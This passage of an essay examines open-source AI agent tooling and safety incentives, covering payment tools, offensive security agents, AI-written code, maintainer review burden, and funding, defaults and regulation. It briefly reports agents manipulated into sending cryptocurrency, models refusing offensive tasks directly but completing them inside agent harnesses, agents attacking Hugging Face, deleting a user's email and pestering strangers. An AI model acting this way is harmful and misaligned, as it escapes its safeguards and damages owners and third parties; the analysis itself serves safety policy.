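The cryptocurrency scheme needed agents that could send money, and such agents are becoming easier to set up. Stein counted 47 MCP servers with payment tools in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. The count was part of a monitoring trial in which the UK AI Security Institute worked with British financial authorities.

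This is about a 34-fold increase, but the total number of public tools grew about 36-fold over the same period. Payment tools therefore seem to have grown about as fast as public tools overall. By February, about 8% of the servers in Stein's catalogue could make payments, which is still a lot for a capability whose mistakes can be so costly. Stein also found that high-stakes financial occupations had more action tools than the pattern across other occupations would suggest.

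The figures are approximate. Human labellers agreed with the AI model's classification of payment servers 83% of the time, and agreement was 0.42 after correcting for chance. The count also covers published servers and doesn't measure how many payments agents made.

Standing orders and trading programs moved money automatically long before agents did. They follow fixed rules, whereas an agent may decide to pay because of something it has read, possibly written by a stranger. According to Stein, criminals have already manipulated agents into transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

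The type of payment matters as much as the number of tools. Suppose an agent gets a $200 payment wrong. If the owner's bank recovers 90% of such losses on average, the mistake costs her $20. With cryptocurrency, which is much harder to recover, it will probably cost her the full $200. Stein found a trend towards tools for cryptocurrency payments, so some of the growth is in the type of payment where safeguards need to come first.

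Some of this growth comes from companies rather than open communities. PayPal and Stripe publish official servers, and a company that earns a fee on each payment has a reason to let agents pay.

### Agents that test security by attacking

Security testers break into systems, with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. An agent that can do this work can also help a criminal, which makes it the hardest kind of tool to classify. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers, including some from 2026, and found that 60 of 113 systems for security work had abilities that were either directly offensive or useful for both attack and defense.

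They then compared how much the purely offensive and purely defensive systems could do without a person.

| Level of autonomy | Offensive systems | Defensive systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0: only makes recommendations | 0 | 5 |
| 1: assists a person | 3 | 15 |
| 2: does parts of the work, with approval at important points | 5 | 10 |
| 3: does the whole task with little or no human involvement | 39 | 5 |
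| Total | 47 | 35 |

Eighty-three percent of the offensive systems worked at the highest level, compared with 14% of the defensive ones. Shahriar and colleagues attributed much of this gap to the developers' goals. Researchers who work on attacks value systems that complete a whole task, and an attack either works or it doesn't, so the agent gets clear feedback. A defensive agent that reacts to a false alarm might disconnect a computer that a hospital needs, so its developers usually keep a person in charge.

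These are research systems, and the levels describe how much authority each has, not how well it works, so the gap doesn't show that attackers are winning. A cautious defensive agent might be excellent at its job. But waiting for approval takes time. If an attacker's agent and a defender's agent find the same flaw at midnight, the attacker's can use it immediately, while the defender's may have to wait until morning for approval.

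The survey also contains evidence that the software around a model, called a harness, can add to the danger. In one study, models often refused offensive tasks when people asked directly but completed them as part of an agent system. In another, removing the part that coordinated several agents cut the success rate on the first attempt by a factor of 13. Open communities build harnesses, so their work could add to risk even when the underlying model is closed and has safeguards.

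### Should defenders build agents that can hack?

In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that defenders need offensive agents of their own. In the past, a shortage of skilled people protected most computer systems, because a tailored attack took too much work to be worth aiming at a small business. An agent can make thousands of attempts cheaply, so it can be profitable even if it isn't very skilled.

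For example, suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and brings in $2,000, so the average attempt earns $2. If each attempt takes $100 of a person's time, the attacker loses $98 on average. If an agent makes each attempt for $1, the attacker gains $1 on average, which makes small businesses worth attacking.

Zhuo and colleagues expect safeguards on models to fail against attackers who control their own models. They conclude that defenders should learn how such attacks will work by building agents that can carry them out. They would restrict these offensive agents to closed, audited test environments and have developers use what they learn to train separate agents that can only defend.

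This is a good argument for building offensive agents but a much weaker one for publishing them, because nobody can ensure that public code stays in an audited environment. Publication helps defenders who can't afford a professional tester, such as a charity with one part-time technician. But the technician still needs time to run the tool and fix the flaws it finds, and a criminal needs to find only one organisation that hasn't done so.

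How much a published tool adds to risk depends on what attackers already have. Another version of a common testing program probably changes little, as with the free tools that Kapoor and colleagues considered. But a harness that lets an unskilled person do what previously took an expert could increase risk a great deal.

Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. They mention a Google agent that reportedly helped stop criminals from exploiting a flaw in 2025, but warn that tools for finding flaws may also help attackers. A tool that finds a flaw and repairs it is therefore safer to publish than one that only shows how to exploit it.

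### Companies were moving the same way

Defenders of open development can reply that agents would have gained these capabilities anyway. Downloads of companies' official MCP servers shifted towards action tools even faster than downloads overall. If volunteers had published nothing, people would still have had agents that could control a browser.

This reply is strong for popular capabilities, because companies have good reasons to supply them. It is weaker for unusual ones, because a company worried about its reputation is unlikely to publish a tool that mainly helps people harass strangers. It also leaves open whether getting a capability earlier adds risk. Outsiders' four-month head start with Google Calendar was harmless, but a similar head start with a payment tool might not be.

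The companies' servers are also an imperfect comparison, because many of them are open source too. Their growth shows that companies as well as volunteers were giving agents more power, but it doesn't show what would have happened if all agent software had been closed.

Closed development is not necessarily safe either. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company published an account of the attack and let outside researchers examine information about it. Newton (2026) pointed out in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* that nothing had required OpenAI to publish so much detail. Closed companies may have had other accidents that outsiders don't know about, which would make open agents look riskier relative to closed ones than they are.

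### Anyone can write the patch, but users have to install it

The other main reply is that anyone can repair open code without waiting for a company. However, Bengio and colleagues noted that a company hosting a closed model can fix it for all its users at once, while the developers of an open model can't be sure that users will adopt a fix. Agent software on people's own computers has the same problem unless it updates itself.

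Suppose 1,000 people use an agent with a serious flaw. Volunteers repair it after one day, and 60% of users install the repair immediately, while the rest do nothing for the remaining 29 days of the month. Users are then exposed for 12,600 user-days. If a company takes ten days to repair the same flaw but updates everyone automatically, the total is 10,000. If 80% of the open agent's users install the volunteers' repair, its total falls to 6,800. The quicker repair is better only if enough people install it, so automatic updates may do more for safety than additional volunteers.

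### Evidence that would show a difference

The cases so far show what can go wrong with agents, but not how much of the harm would have happened without open development. Better records could show this.

To test whether open tools make harms happen sooner, researchers would need three dates for each capability: when the first open tool appeared, when the first closed product offered the same thing, and when somebody first used it to do harm. If harms regularly began after the open tool but before the closed product, and investigators could trace them to the open tool, that would be good evidence that openness had brought them forward. For payments, investigators would need to find out which tool an agent used in each theft or mistaken transfer.

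The most useful accident figure would be the number per 1,000 hours of use, for open and closed agents doing similar work with similar permissions. Incident reports would also need to record the harness, the model and the settings. Without the settings, nobody could tell whether an accident happened because the agent was open or because its owner had turned off approvals, which many closed products also allow.

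For deliberate misuse, investigators would have to find out whether attackers used published tools and whether they could have managed without them. A skilled group that downloads a public tool to save an afternoon's work has gained little. There would be much stronger evidence that open development had spread the harm if people with no technical training began using public harnesses to carry out attacks that had previously required experts.

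When a registry removes a type of tool or starts scanning for it, researchers could also check whether the related harm falls or whether people get the same tool elsewhere. They could have done this when ClawHub introduced scanning in 2026, but only if they had counted harmful skills the same way before and after the change.

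## How AI-written code changes what gets built

The programmer left out the message check because it would have taken her 40 hours. Much of the pessimists' case depends on such work taking that long, but AI coding agents are reducing the time it takes. Stein found signs of AI help in 6% of new MCP servers in January 2025 and in 62% by February 2026.

Stein searched each server's GitHub records for four signs of AI use: a line crediting an AI tool as co-author, a settings file for such a tool, activity by a known AI account, and a mention of an AI tool in the notes on a change. One sign was enough to count a server as AI-assisted, but it had to date from the server's first 30 days, to exclude servers whose developers only started using AI later.

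This method misses a lot of AI help, because people who copy code from a chatbot leave no trace. As a check, Stein ran a commercial detector of AI-written text on the introductory pages of 197 projects. It flagged 85, of which the search for traces had caught only 24. The two methods measure different things, since people can write the code themselves and let a chatbot write the introduction. The true level is probably higher than 62%, but growth may be slower than it looks, because some programmers were switching from chatbots to agents that sign their work.

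AI help is just as common in other new software. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found that 72% to 76% of projects that began after August 2025 used coding agents, compared with 26% to 33% of older ones. As von Hippel would expect, a large share of the new projects were agent software, with labels such as "mcp", "openclaw" and "agent-skills".

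### Which safeguards become worth building

Under the build-or-buy rule, people build a tool when it is worth more to them than the time it takes, so they build more tools for narrower needs when code costs less to write. Nobody built the installer worth $60 to each user when it cost $500 to build. If AI cuts the cost to $50, any single user has a reason to build it.

By making code easier to produce, AI also brings in new builders. In vibe coding, people describe the software they want and accept the AI's code after reading little or none of it. *From Prompting to Verification*, a 2026 survey of vibe coders, found that the motive most closely tied to non-developers was being able to build software they otherwise couldn't.

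The effect on safeguards depends on who benefits. Suppose AI cuts the work on each safeguard from 40 hours to four (the numbers are invented).

| Safeguard | Hours it saves its builder | Hours it saves others | Built at 40 hours? | Built at 4 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup of the agent's files | 45 | 3,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Check for private information in messages | 5 | 5,000 | No | Yes |
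| Limit on how often the agent may message a stranger | 1 | 5,000 | No | No |
| Approval before every command | −20 | 50 | No | No |

The message check is the main success, because four hours of work now saves 5,005 hours. The limit on messages to strangers would do almost as much good, but it still isn't worth its builder's time. Approvals wouldn't be worth it to her even if the code took no time to write, because she doesn't want to click on them every day. Faster coding therefore gets people to build safeguards that help them a little, but not those that only help people like Daniel.

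AI-written code also changes what happens when people wait for each other to build a tool. In the earlier example, two programmers would each gain 60 hours from a tool that took 40 to build, and there was a 44% chance that neither built it. If the tool takes four hours, then by the same reasoning the chance that neither builds it falls below half a percent, but the chance that both build it is 87%. This may partly explain why there are 18 versions of the same Gmail tool.

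Stein noted that fewer tools may also become public if agents can reliably write them whenever they need them. If fifty people each have an agent write a message check and keep it private, all fifty get some protection, but nobody else can copy the best version or point out its mistakes.

Software tests, one form of protection, have become more common in vibe-coded projects. *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?* (Hora, Montandon and Petrillo, 2026) examined 335 projects whose creators described them as vibe-coded. Of those that began between February and June 2025, 31% had tests, compared with 65% of those from July to November 2026. Overall, 53% had tests, close to the 57% in a comparison group of projects of similar size, age and popularity. One likely reason for the rise is that agents now often write tests unprompted to check their own work. The researchers didn't assess the tests'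 quality, and tests mostly protect the project's own author.

A safeguard also has to be maintained after it is written. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a review of the research, counted 34 findings that vibe coding raised short-term productivity and three that it lowered it. On long-term maintainability, 15 findings were negative and two were positive. The Linux Foundation's report on AI and software security found that coding tools add to the work of updating components, according to OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026).

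### The argument that vibe coding kills open source

Four economists have argued that cheap code could shrink open source. The model that Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) set out in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* begins with a developer who builds a software package before she knows how good it will be. Once she knows, she decides whether to share it. Sharing has a cost, *τ*, which covers documentation, packaging and upkeep. If the package would attract *n* users and each is worth *π* to her, she shares it when

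*π* × *n* ≥ *τ*

The reward *π* comes from people who deal with the project directly. For example, they might find the developer's paid services in its documentation, or report a bug and later offer her a job.

Once AI agents are available, a share *v* of users let an agent handle the package for them. Development costs fall, because developers use existing packages to make new ones and AI makes those packages easier to use. But users who go through an agent never see the documentation or learn the developer's name, so the developer's average reward per user falls from *π* to *π*(1 − *v*). Fewer developers then find it worthwhile to build and share software, which leaves less to build on and raises costs for the next developer.

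The saving depends on *β*, the share of existing software in the making of new software, and on *θ*, which measures how readily people switch between using a package directly and using it through AI. The cost of building is multiplied by (1 − *v*)^(*β*/*θ*). If *v* is 70%, *β* is one third and *θ* is 3, the cost falls by about 12% while the reward falls by 70%. Koren and colleagues calculated that this saving could offset only about an 11% fall in the reward.

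The timing also matters. At first, developers use AI but their users still read the documentation. The table shows the results of the model's formulas, using these values and the paper's estimates for the others.

| Change from a world without AI | Only developers use AI | 70% of users go through AI too |
|---|---|---|
| Packages built | +16% | −74% |
| Packages shared | None | −70% |
| Average quality of shared packages | +5% | −5% |
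| Benefit to users | +5% | −36% |

The result depends most on the assumption that attention from direct users is the developer's only reward. With *v* at 70%, open source would keep its size only if at least 84% of her reward came from elsewhere, such as business contracts or grants.

The model also assumes that people switch between direct and AI use more easily than they switch between packages. Koren and colleagues found no direct estimates of how easily people switch between open-source packages, so they borrowed one from a study of video games. Their estimate of AI's productivity gains comes from experiments with earlier coding assistants, so the 12% saving may well be too low for today's agents.

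However, reducing the cost of building software further wouldn't by itself bring back the lost packages, because the number of shared packages in the model depends only on the reward per user and the cost of sharing. Koren and colleagues hold the cost of sharing fixed, but AI could lower it by writing documentation and helping with upkeep. By their formula, if AI also cut that cost by 70%, developers would share as many packages as before.

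The model also leaves out people who build software for their own use. Someone who writes a calendar skill because she wants one gets most of her reward before anyone else sees it, and such need ranked first among contributors' motives in the Linux Foundation's 2020 survey. The model therefore applies poorly to short skills. It better fits large packages whose maintainers earn their living from the attention their work attracts, and many agent tools depend on such packages.

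### Are users going quiet?

Koren and colleagues' most striking evidence comes from Tailwind CSS, a popular toolkit for styling web pages. Its creator reported that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by nearly 80%, even though more people than ever were using Tailwind. They also cite research finding that ChatGPT cut activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, by about 25% within six months. Both cases show attention moving away from these sites, but one company's revenue can fall for many reasons, and neither case shows developers sharing less software.

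Later studies have mixed results. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) compared projects before and after they adopted AI. Issues (reports and requests that people post to a project) fell from 29.6% to 19.2% of the items opened, and the rest were pull requests. The share of issues could have fallen because users posted fewer of them or because AI led to more pull requests. The study found no broad decline in code quality.

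The best evidence against the model's central claim is *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 120,918 bug reports from 101 projects. The total number of reports stayed fairly stable from January 2024 to September 2026, while vibe coding took off. But the study sampled popular projects that were still receiving issues in 2026, so it would have missed projects whose users had stopped filing them.

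*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review by other researchers, already uses the model to explain findings that AI-assisted code contains more faults. Those findings come from companies with products to sell. They also concern code quality, so they don't show whether maintainers lose attention.

### How projects responded to the flood

In 2026, many maintainers received too many pull requests. A stranger could produce a long, plausible one in minutes, but somebody still had to read it.

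*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) examines 281 policies on AI contributions. Of these, 245 came from the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub, about one in eight of which had such a policy, and 36 came from other well-known projects and organisations. Most policies (83.3%) permitted or encouraged AI-written code, and 14.9% banned it. But 67.3% required a person to be closely involved, usually by understanding and testing the change, and 48.8% required contributors to say that they had used AI.

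The policies also described what maintainers would do about low-quality AI work, which programmers call slop. Of the 188 measures that Hora and colleagues counted, 48% were closing pull requests with little or no review, 21% were banning users and 14% were refusing contributions from fully autonomous agents. The terminal program Ghostty keeps a public list of offenders that other projects can use. PocketBase, a small database program, temporarily stopped taking pull requests from outsiders.

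Some rules will make AI help harder to measure. Requests, a widely used Python library, accepts AI-assisted code only if the contributor deletes any line crediting the AI as co-author. Such lines are one of the traces that Stein searched for.

Robles and German (*You can contribute if you*, 2026) studied the reasons behind such policies in 209 projects, 42 of which banned AI contributions. The most common reason for a ban was the burden on maintainers, cited by 34 of the 42, followed closely by code quality. Only three cited security specifically. The sample deliberately included many projects that reject AI, so it is better evidence of why projects ban AI than of how many do.

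Several projects, including NumPy and Matplotlib, allow AI-written code but forbid AI-written bug reports. Robles and German explained that maintainers can test code, but a report of an imaginary bug looks like a report of a real one until somebody has spent time trying to reproduce it.

They also argued that maintainers used to be able to judge a newcomer's commitment by the effort behind a pull request. Someone who had struggled through a first one was probably serious, so even a weak one could be worth a patient review. The makers of the Zig programming language ban AI contributions partly for this reason, since they review code partly to develop future maintainers. If a polished pull request no longer shows skill or commitment, it should also impress employers less, which would weaken the signalling motive for routine work.

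### Finding flaws and judging them

The share of bug reports involving AI grew from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Liu and colleagues. In most of these cases, a person had run into the problem and used AI to diagnose it or write it up. Reports of bugs that AI had found itself rose from 23 in 2025 to 372 in the first nine months of 2026. These figures rely on signs of AI use in the discussions, so they are probably too low.

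When maintainers reached a verdict, they confirmed AI-involved reports about as often as others, after adjusting for project and period. The confirmed share was rising by about five percentage points a quarter. But maintainers reached no clear verdict on 62% of the bugs that AI had found itself, and they rejected 24% of AI-written demonstrations of a bug, compared with 5% of others. Reports were more likely to be right when people had used AI to reproduce the problem, but using it to write the text made no difference.

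By January 2026, fewer than 5% of the security reports sent to curl, a data transfer program with many billions of installations, described a real vulnerability. The project soon stopped paying rewards for reports. By April the share had recovered to about 16%. In his October talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026), who leads the project, said that he was receiving many reports and that their quality was high. Several people often run the same AI tools and send him the same flaw.

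When a larger share of reports are correct, maintainers spend less time for each real vulnerability they find. If a report takes five hours to assess (an invented figure), they spend 100 hours per real vulnerability when 5% of reports are right, and about 31 hours when 16% are. But if three times as many reports arrive, the total time triples. Stenberg said that each report takes hours or even days to assess, and that better reports take longer. The reports rarely include a fix, although fixing a vulnerability is usually quick once he has confirmed it.

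AI can write fixes too, but somebody has to check them. *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) is an interview with a co-author of a study which found that half of AI-written fixes for security flaws don't work. A failed fix can be worse than none if it leads the maintainer to close the report.

### Is human review now the bottleneck?

Judging reported flaws is clearly the slow step at curl, where finding flaws takes little effort and fixing them is quick, but judging them takes days. The wider evidence suggests the same but is weaker. In the study of 101 projects, the share of AI-involved reports without a clear verdict rose from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2026, though maintainers had also had less time to deal with the recent ones. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a warning from authors at the Association for Computing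 Machinery that coding tools add review work to projects that often lack reliable funding for upkeep.

Maintainers can also use AI to review code, as curl's already do. Liu and colleagues found AI involved in 3.4% of maintainers' replies in 2026, up from 0.07% in 2024. If AI reviewers become dependable, the shortage could ease. Stenberg has found that AI is very good at finding bugs but still weak at judging whether a bug threatens security, which is what he most needs help with.

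Like review, getting repairs to users is slow. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) noted that publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in all software passed 100,000 for the year in November 2026, more than double the total for 2025. It also described outages at Microsoft, Apple and other organisations, which suggested that hurried repairs were breaking things. Waiting is also risky. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. Open projects often give such clues when they publish a repair, before most users have installed it.

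The programmer can now write the message check in an afternoon and run it on her own computer. For the check to protect the other 5,000 people, it has to be added to OpenClaw itself, and a maintainer has to find the time to review it.

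## What can move effort towards safety tools

Somebody could pay an OpenClaw maintainer to review the programmer's message check, and OpenClaw could then turn it on by default. ClawHub could refuse messaging skills that bypass the check, and a law could make companies legally responsible for the messages their agents send. Each measure changes the incentives of a different group, so the best choice depends on why the safeguard is missing.

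| Measure | What it changes | Where it helps most | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants and salaries | Gives people time for dull work | Review, repairs and upkeep | Users may not install the result |
| Bounties and prizes | Add money to the fun and credit of success | Flaws that take rare skill to find | Somebody has to judge the entries |
| Safe defaults | Make protection the choice that takes no effort | Safeguards that few owners would install | Users can turn them off |
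| Registry rules | Make a check the price of being listed | Steps that take an author a minute | Authors may comply in form only |
| Early access | Gives defenders a strong tool before attackers | Widely used software | Somebody has to choose the defenders |
| Legal duties | Make neglect expensive for companies | Harm that doesn't cost a company sales | Volunteers may get extra work |

### Grants and paid maintainers

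Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that pays for open-source security work, had made over 70 grants totaling more than $20 million by March 2026. That month the Linux Foundation (2026) announced another $12.5 million from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Alpha-Omega manages the money with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), whose *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists $5.8 million invested in 14 critical projects.

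The companies gave the money because AI tools were sending maintainers more reports of flaws than they could handle. Some of the donors sell the models behind such tools. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux kernel, warned in the announcement that "grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem". He thought maintainers also needed OpenSSF's practical help sorting reports.

Drupal, a program for building websites, is an example of a grant being used to address the shortage of reviewers. Alpha-Omega paid for several part-time security engineers to work with Drupal's volunteers for six months. After six weeks, the Drupal Association found that review was becoming the main constraint there too, according to The DropTimes' *Drupal Association Reports First Six Weeks of AI Security Initiative*. By the end of October, Alpha-Omega reported that the initiative had handled 256 AI-assisted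 security advisories in five months. This figure doesn't show how much the grant helped, because nobody knows how many advisories the volunteers would have handled alone.

The engineers also built tools to reduce their own workload. Alpha-Omega describes five skills, along with a set of rules for finding particular types of flaw and a program that sorts about 40,000 old security emails. This fits von Hippel's concept of user innovation. Paying people to do the dull work gave them a need for better tools, so a grant for review may also produce safety tools that no funder thought to ask for.

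The GitHub Secure Open Source Fund makes smaller grants to more projects. Each project gets $10,000, with $6,000 paid during a three-week course and the rest at security check-ins after six and twelve months. At $50 an hour, this would pay for 200 hours of programming. GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale* (2025) reports that the 71 projects in the first two sessions fixed more than 1,100 flaws detected by GitHub's scanner. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) reports that 99% of the 67 projects in the third session finished with the core security features turned on. Some of these projects presumably had them on already, and neither figure has a comparison group.

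OpenClaw was among the 50 projects in the fourth session. According to GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security*, OpenClaw wrote an incident response plan, audited its automated build steps and made more use of GitHub's security tools. These changes protect the project and its users, but none of them limits what an agent can send to Daniel.

Governments can pay for work that companies have no reason to support. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, now part of the Sovereign Tech Agency, had invested more than €23.5 million in over 60 technologies by November 2024 (Groh and Krakenbürger, *The Sovereign Tech Fund*). Its contracts start at €50,000. *Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026) estimated the fund's effect on four of its 187 projects by comparing each one with a combination of similar unfunded projects. Funding led to more code changes, pull requests and new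 issues, but had no significant effect on the number of releases, contributors or closed issues.

The funding seems to have increased the work done by existing contributors without attracting new ones. Domenech Burin works for the agency. The four projects were among its oldest, so the result may not apply to the other 183. The study also measured activity rather than security. The Atlantic Council's *O$$ security* compared funding with security scores and found a moderate correlation for some types of general funding, but this may be because well-run projects are better at raising money.

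### Does payment drive out voluntary work?

Paying people for something they enjoy might make them enjoy it less, which economists call crowding out. If this happened often, a grant could reduce volunteer work on a project by more than the amount of work it funded.

Conti, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source*, studied GitHub Sponsors, a scheme launched in 2019 that lets people and companies send money to developers. They compared 14,892 developers who had signed up with 87,310 randomly chosen developers who hadn't, before and after the launch. According to NBER's *Open-Source Software Creators* (2024), developers started about 54% more new projects after signing up, relative to the others, although signing up didn't itself bring any money. After their first sponsorship, they started 16% fewer new projects and did less community work, but they didn't make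 fewer code changes. The researchers found no sign that the size of the payment mattered.

In a second study of the same scheme, *Sponsorship Funding in Open-Source Software*, Medappa, Tunc and Li found more encouraging results for upkeep. Sponsored developers reviewed more pull requests and submitted about as many of their own as before. But they answered fewer questions on Stack Overflow, and those most involved in open source did less new work.

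This trade-off may be good for safety tooling. Agent communities already have 18 versions of the same Gmail tool, so they can lose some new projects without much harm in return for more review. But sponsorship is usually a gift with no required task, so a contract to maintain a sandbox might affect people differently.

The broadest evidence comes from *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (Omidmand and Nosratabadi, 2026), which combined 41 studies of open source and similar projects. People who were paid or valued money tended to enjoy the work slightly more (a correlation of 0.21), the opposite of what we would expect if pay crowded out enjoyment. But companies may hire people who already enjoy the work, so the correlation can't show how starting to pay a volunteer would affect their enjoyment.

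Being paid had a correlation of 0.34 with effort, compared with 0.17 for expecting or wanting money. This suggests that pay works largely by freeing up time. The researchers combined needing the software and wanting to return a favour into one motive, the only one without a reliable link to effort. They suggested that people who fix their own problem often stop once it is solved. This helps explain why user innovation can produce a tool that nobody maintains.

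Small gifts may not free up much of a maintainer's time. In an earlier survey, *Who, What, Why and How?* (2021), half of sponsored maintainers said sponsorship motivated them a great deal or fully, but 22.5% said it didn't motivate them at all. The researchers thought the amounts were often too small to rely on.

### Bounties and prizes

A bounty pays anyone who finds a flaw. Google raised its top rewards by up to 200% in July 2024, and *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the flaws reported to Google before and after. Reports of high-value flaws increased, experienced researchers turned to more serious targets, and a few highly productive newcomers joined. The total number of flaws rose by about 37%, but the evidence that the higher rewards caused the overall rise was inconclusive.

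Google has engineers to judge the reports, while many open-source projects have only a few volunteers. The curl project ended its bounty on 31 January 2026 because of a flood of poor reports, but the number of reports didn't fall, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026). Most people who reported flaws to curl evidently had reasons other than money, such as credit or practice. Liu and colleagues also cite Google's decision to pause part of its own open-source bounty programme on 1 October, amid a surge of AI spam.

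Bounties add a reward where enjoyment and signalling already provide one. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding* (2024) advises projects to introduce bounties only after basic security practices are in place, because bounties can overwhelm a project that is short of maintainers.

A prize for a finished safeguard might work better if software could judge the entries. For example, a funder could offer $20,000 for the first message filter that catches 95% of planted leaks and blocks fewer than 1% of harmless messages. The funder would keep the test messages secret, and only a winning entry would need careful human review.

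### Why a default can do more than a better tool

When few people use a safeguard, improving it does little good. Suppose a message check stops 60% of leaks where it is installed, but only 5% of users install it (these numbers are invented). If all users are equally likely to have leaks, the check stops 3% of all leaks. A version that stops 90% where installed would raise this to 4.5%. If the harness turned on the original version by default and 85% of users left it on, it would stop 51%.

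Defaults are especially useful for protecting strangers. An owner who gains nothing from a limit on unwanted messages has no reason to look for one, but she also has little reason to turn off one that is on by default if it rarely bothers her. A default is the only measure that can protect Daniel even if the owner doesn't care about him and nobody threatens her with a penalty.

However, the default has to interrupt the owner rarely. In the earlier example, approving every command took her 25 hours a year and saved her only five. If the harness asked only about the riskiest command each day, approvals would take her half an hour a year. Even if they prevented only half as many accidents, they would save her 2.5 hours, so she would have a reason to keep them on.

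Participants in the forum that Carter and Hermansen summarised similarly recommended permissions that change with each transaction, comparing an agent to a child with a parent's credit card and a spending limit. They offered no measurements of how much such limits reduce accidents. A harness developer could collect some by randomly assigning new users different defaults, then comparing how many users keep them on and how many report trouble.

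### Registry rules

A registry can make safety a condition of being listed. If ClawHub required every skill that changes something to include a step for checking the result, authors who want users would have a reason to take a minute to write one. Some would paste in a useless line, so the registry would also have to run a sample of skills to test whether their checks work.

Rules about publishing are easier to enforce because they don't require anyone to judge the content. In October 2026 Open VSX, a registry of extensions for code editors, introduced trusted publishing, which Alpha-Omega promoted as a safer alternative to long-lived access tokens. A thief can use a stolen token to publish under the author's name for months, while trusted publishing uses a credential that soon expires. It doesn't stop an author who is malicious from the start, and it is too new to have shown results.

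Registries can also give reviewers credit. Omidmand and Nosratabadi found that wanting a reputation correlated with effort (0.35) on platforms that display points, ranks or badges, but not on platforms that don't. Only three samples came from platforms without such displays, so the contrast is tentative. But ClawHub could easily show who had reviewed each skill, which would let employers see some work they currently never see.

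### Giving defenders a head start

A company whose model is good at finding software flaws can let trusted defenders use it before anyone else, which is called differential access. Maintainers of widely used software can then fix flaws before attackers use the model to look for them.

The benefit of giving maintainers early access to a new model depends on how fast they repair flaws. For example, a model might find 40 flaws in a program whose maintainers repair one a day. If attackers get the model at the same time, the flaws are exposed for a combined 820 days. With a 30-day head start, only ten flaws remain when attackers get the model, and the total falls 93%, to 55 days. If each repair takes four days, the same head start reduces the total by only 34%, from 3,280 days to about 2,180. Early access therefore helps a project much more if it also has paid reviewers.

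Most of the help that agent projects have received is cheaper access to products rather than earlier access. OpenAI gave OpenClaw access to its Codex Security program, for example. According to GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*, the fund offered each project in its fourth session $100,000 in credits for Microsoft's cloud service, ten times the cash grant, and a subscription to GitHub's AI coding assistant. Microsoft owns GitHub, so the offer fits the usual pattern of companies giving away things that bring customers to their products. Credits can pay for scanning code but not for a maintainer's time to review the results.

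### The European reporting duty

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting in their digital products, as well as severe security incidents. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out the deadlines. A manufacturer must send a warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem and a fuller notice within 72 hours. For an exploited flaw, a final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to national response teams and to ENISA.

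The duty also covers open-source stewards (organisations, such as foundations, that support a project) to the extent that they take part in developing the product. A volunteer who gives away a calendar skill is neither a manufacturer nor a steward. A company that sells a product built on OpenClaw in Europe would have to report, which gives it a new reason to help OpenClaw notice attacks early.

Reporting by itself doesn't oblige anyone to write a safeguard. It also misses many harms that agents cause without an attacker exploiting a flaw, such as when Summer Yue's agent deleted her email or when an agent pesters a stranger. The Act's full requirements apply from December 2027 (Brombach, 2026, *CRA Reporting*). The reporting duty is less than three months old, so it is too early to tell whether it has led companies to spend more on security.

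### Choosing between two safeguards

A funder can compare safeguards by estimating how much harm each dollar would prevent. If *p* is the chance that somebody would build the safeguard anyway, *n* the number of people who would adopt it, *h* the hours of harm it prevents per adopter, and *c* its cost, the benefit per dollar is

(1 − *p*) × *n* × *h* ÷ *c*

The table uses invented numbers to apply this to two safeguards for an agent with 100,000 users. The limit on messages costs more because the grant also pays maintainers to review it.

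| | Scanner for harmful skills | Limit on messages to strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that somebody builds it anyway | 80% | 10% |
| People who adopt it | 30,000 | 2,000 |
| Hours of harm prevented per adopter | 2 | 5 |
| Cost | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Expected hours prevented by the grant | 12,000 | 9,000 |
| Hours prevented per $1,000 | 400 | 225 |

The scanner is the better choice, even with an 80% chance that a security company will build one anyway. But if that chance is 90%, the scanner's figure falls to 200 hours and the limit becomes the better choice.

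Wider adoption can also reverse the ranking. The limit has only 2,000 adopters because it is a separate download that mostly helps other people. It would overtake the scanner at about 3,600 adopters. If OpenClaw's maintainers turned it on by default and 40,000 people left it on, the grant would prevent 4,500 hours of harm per $1,000, more than ten times the scanner's figure. The funder should therefore ask the maintainers whether they would accept the limit before she pays anyone to write it.

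The formula doesn't account for safeguards that would have been built later without the grant. If a company would have released the same scanner six months later, the funder should count only the harm prevented in those six months.

### Bad choices, extra work and help for attackers

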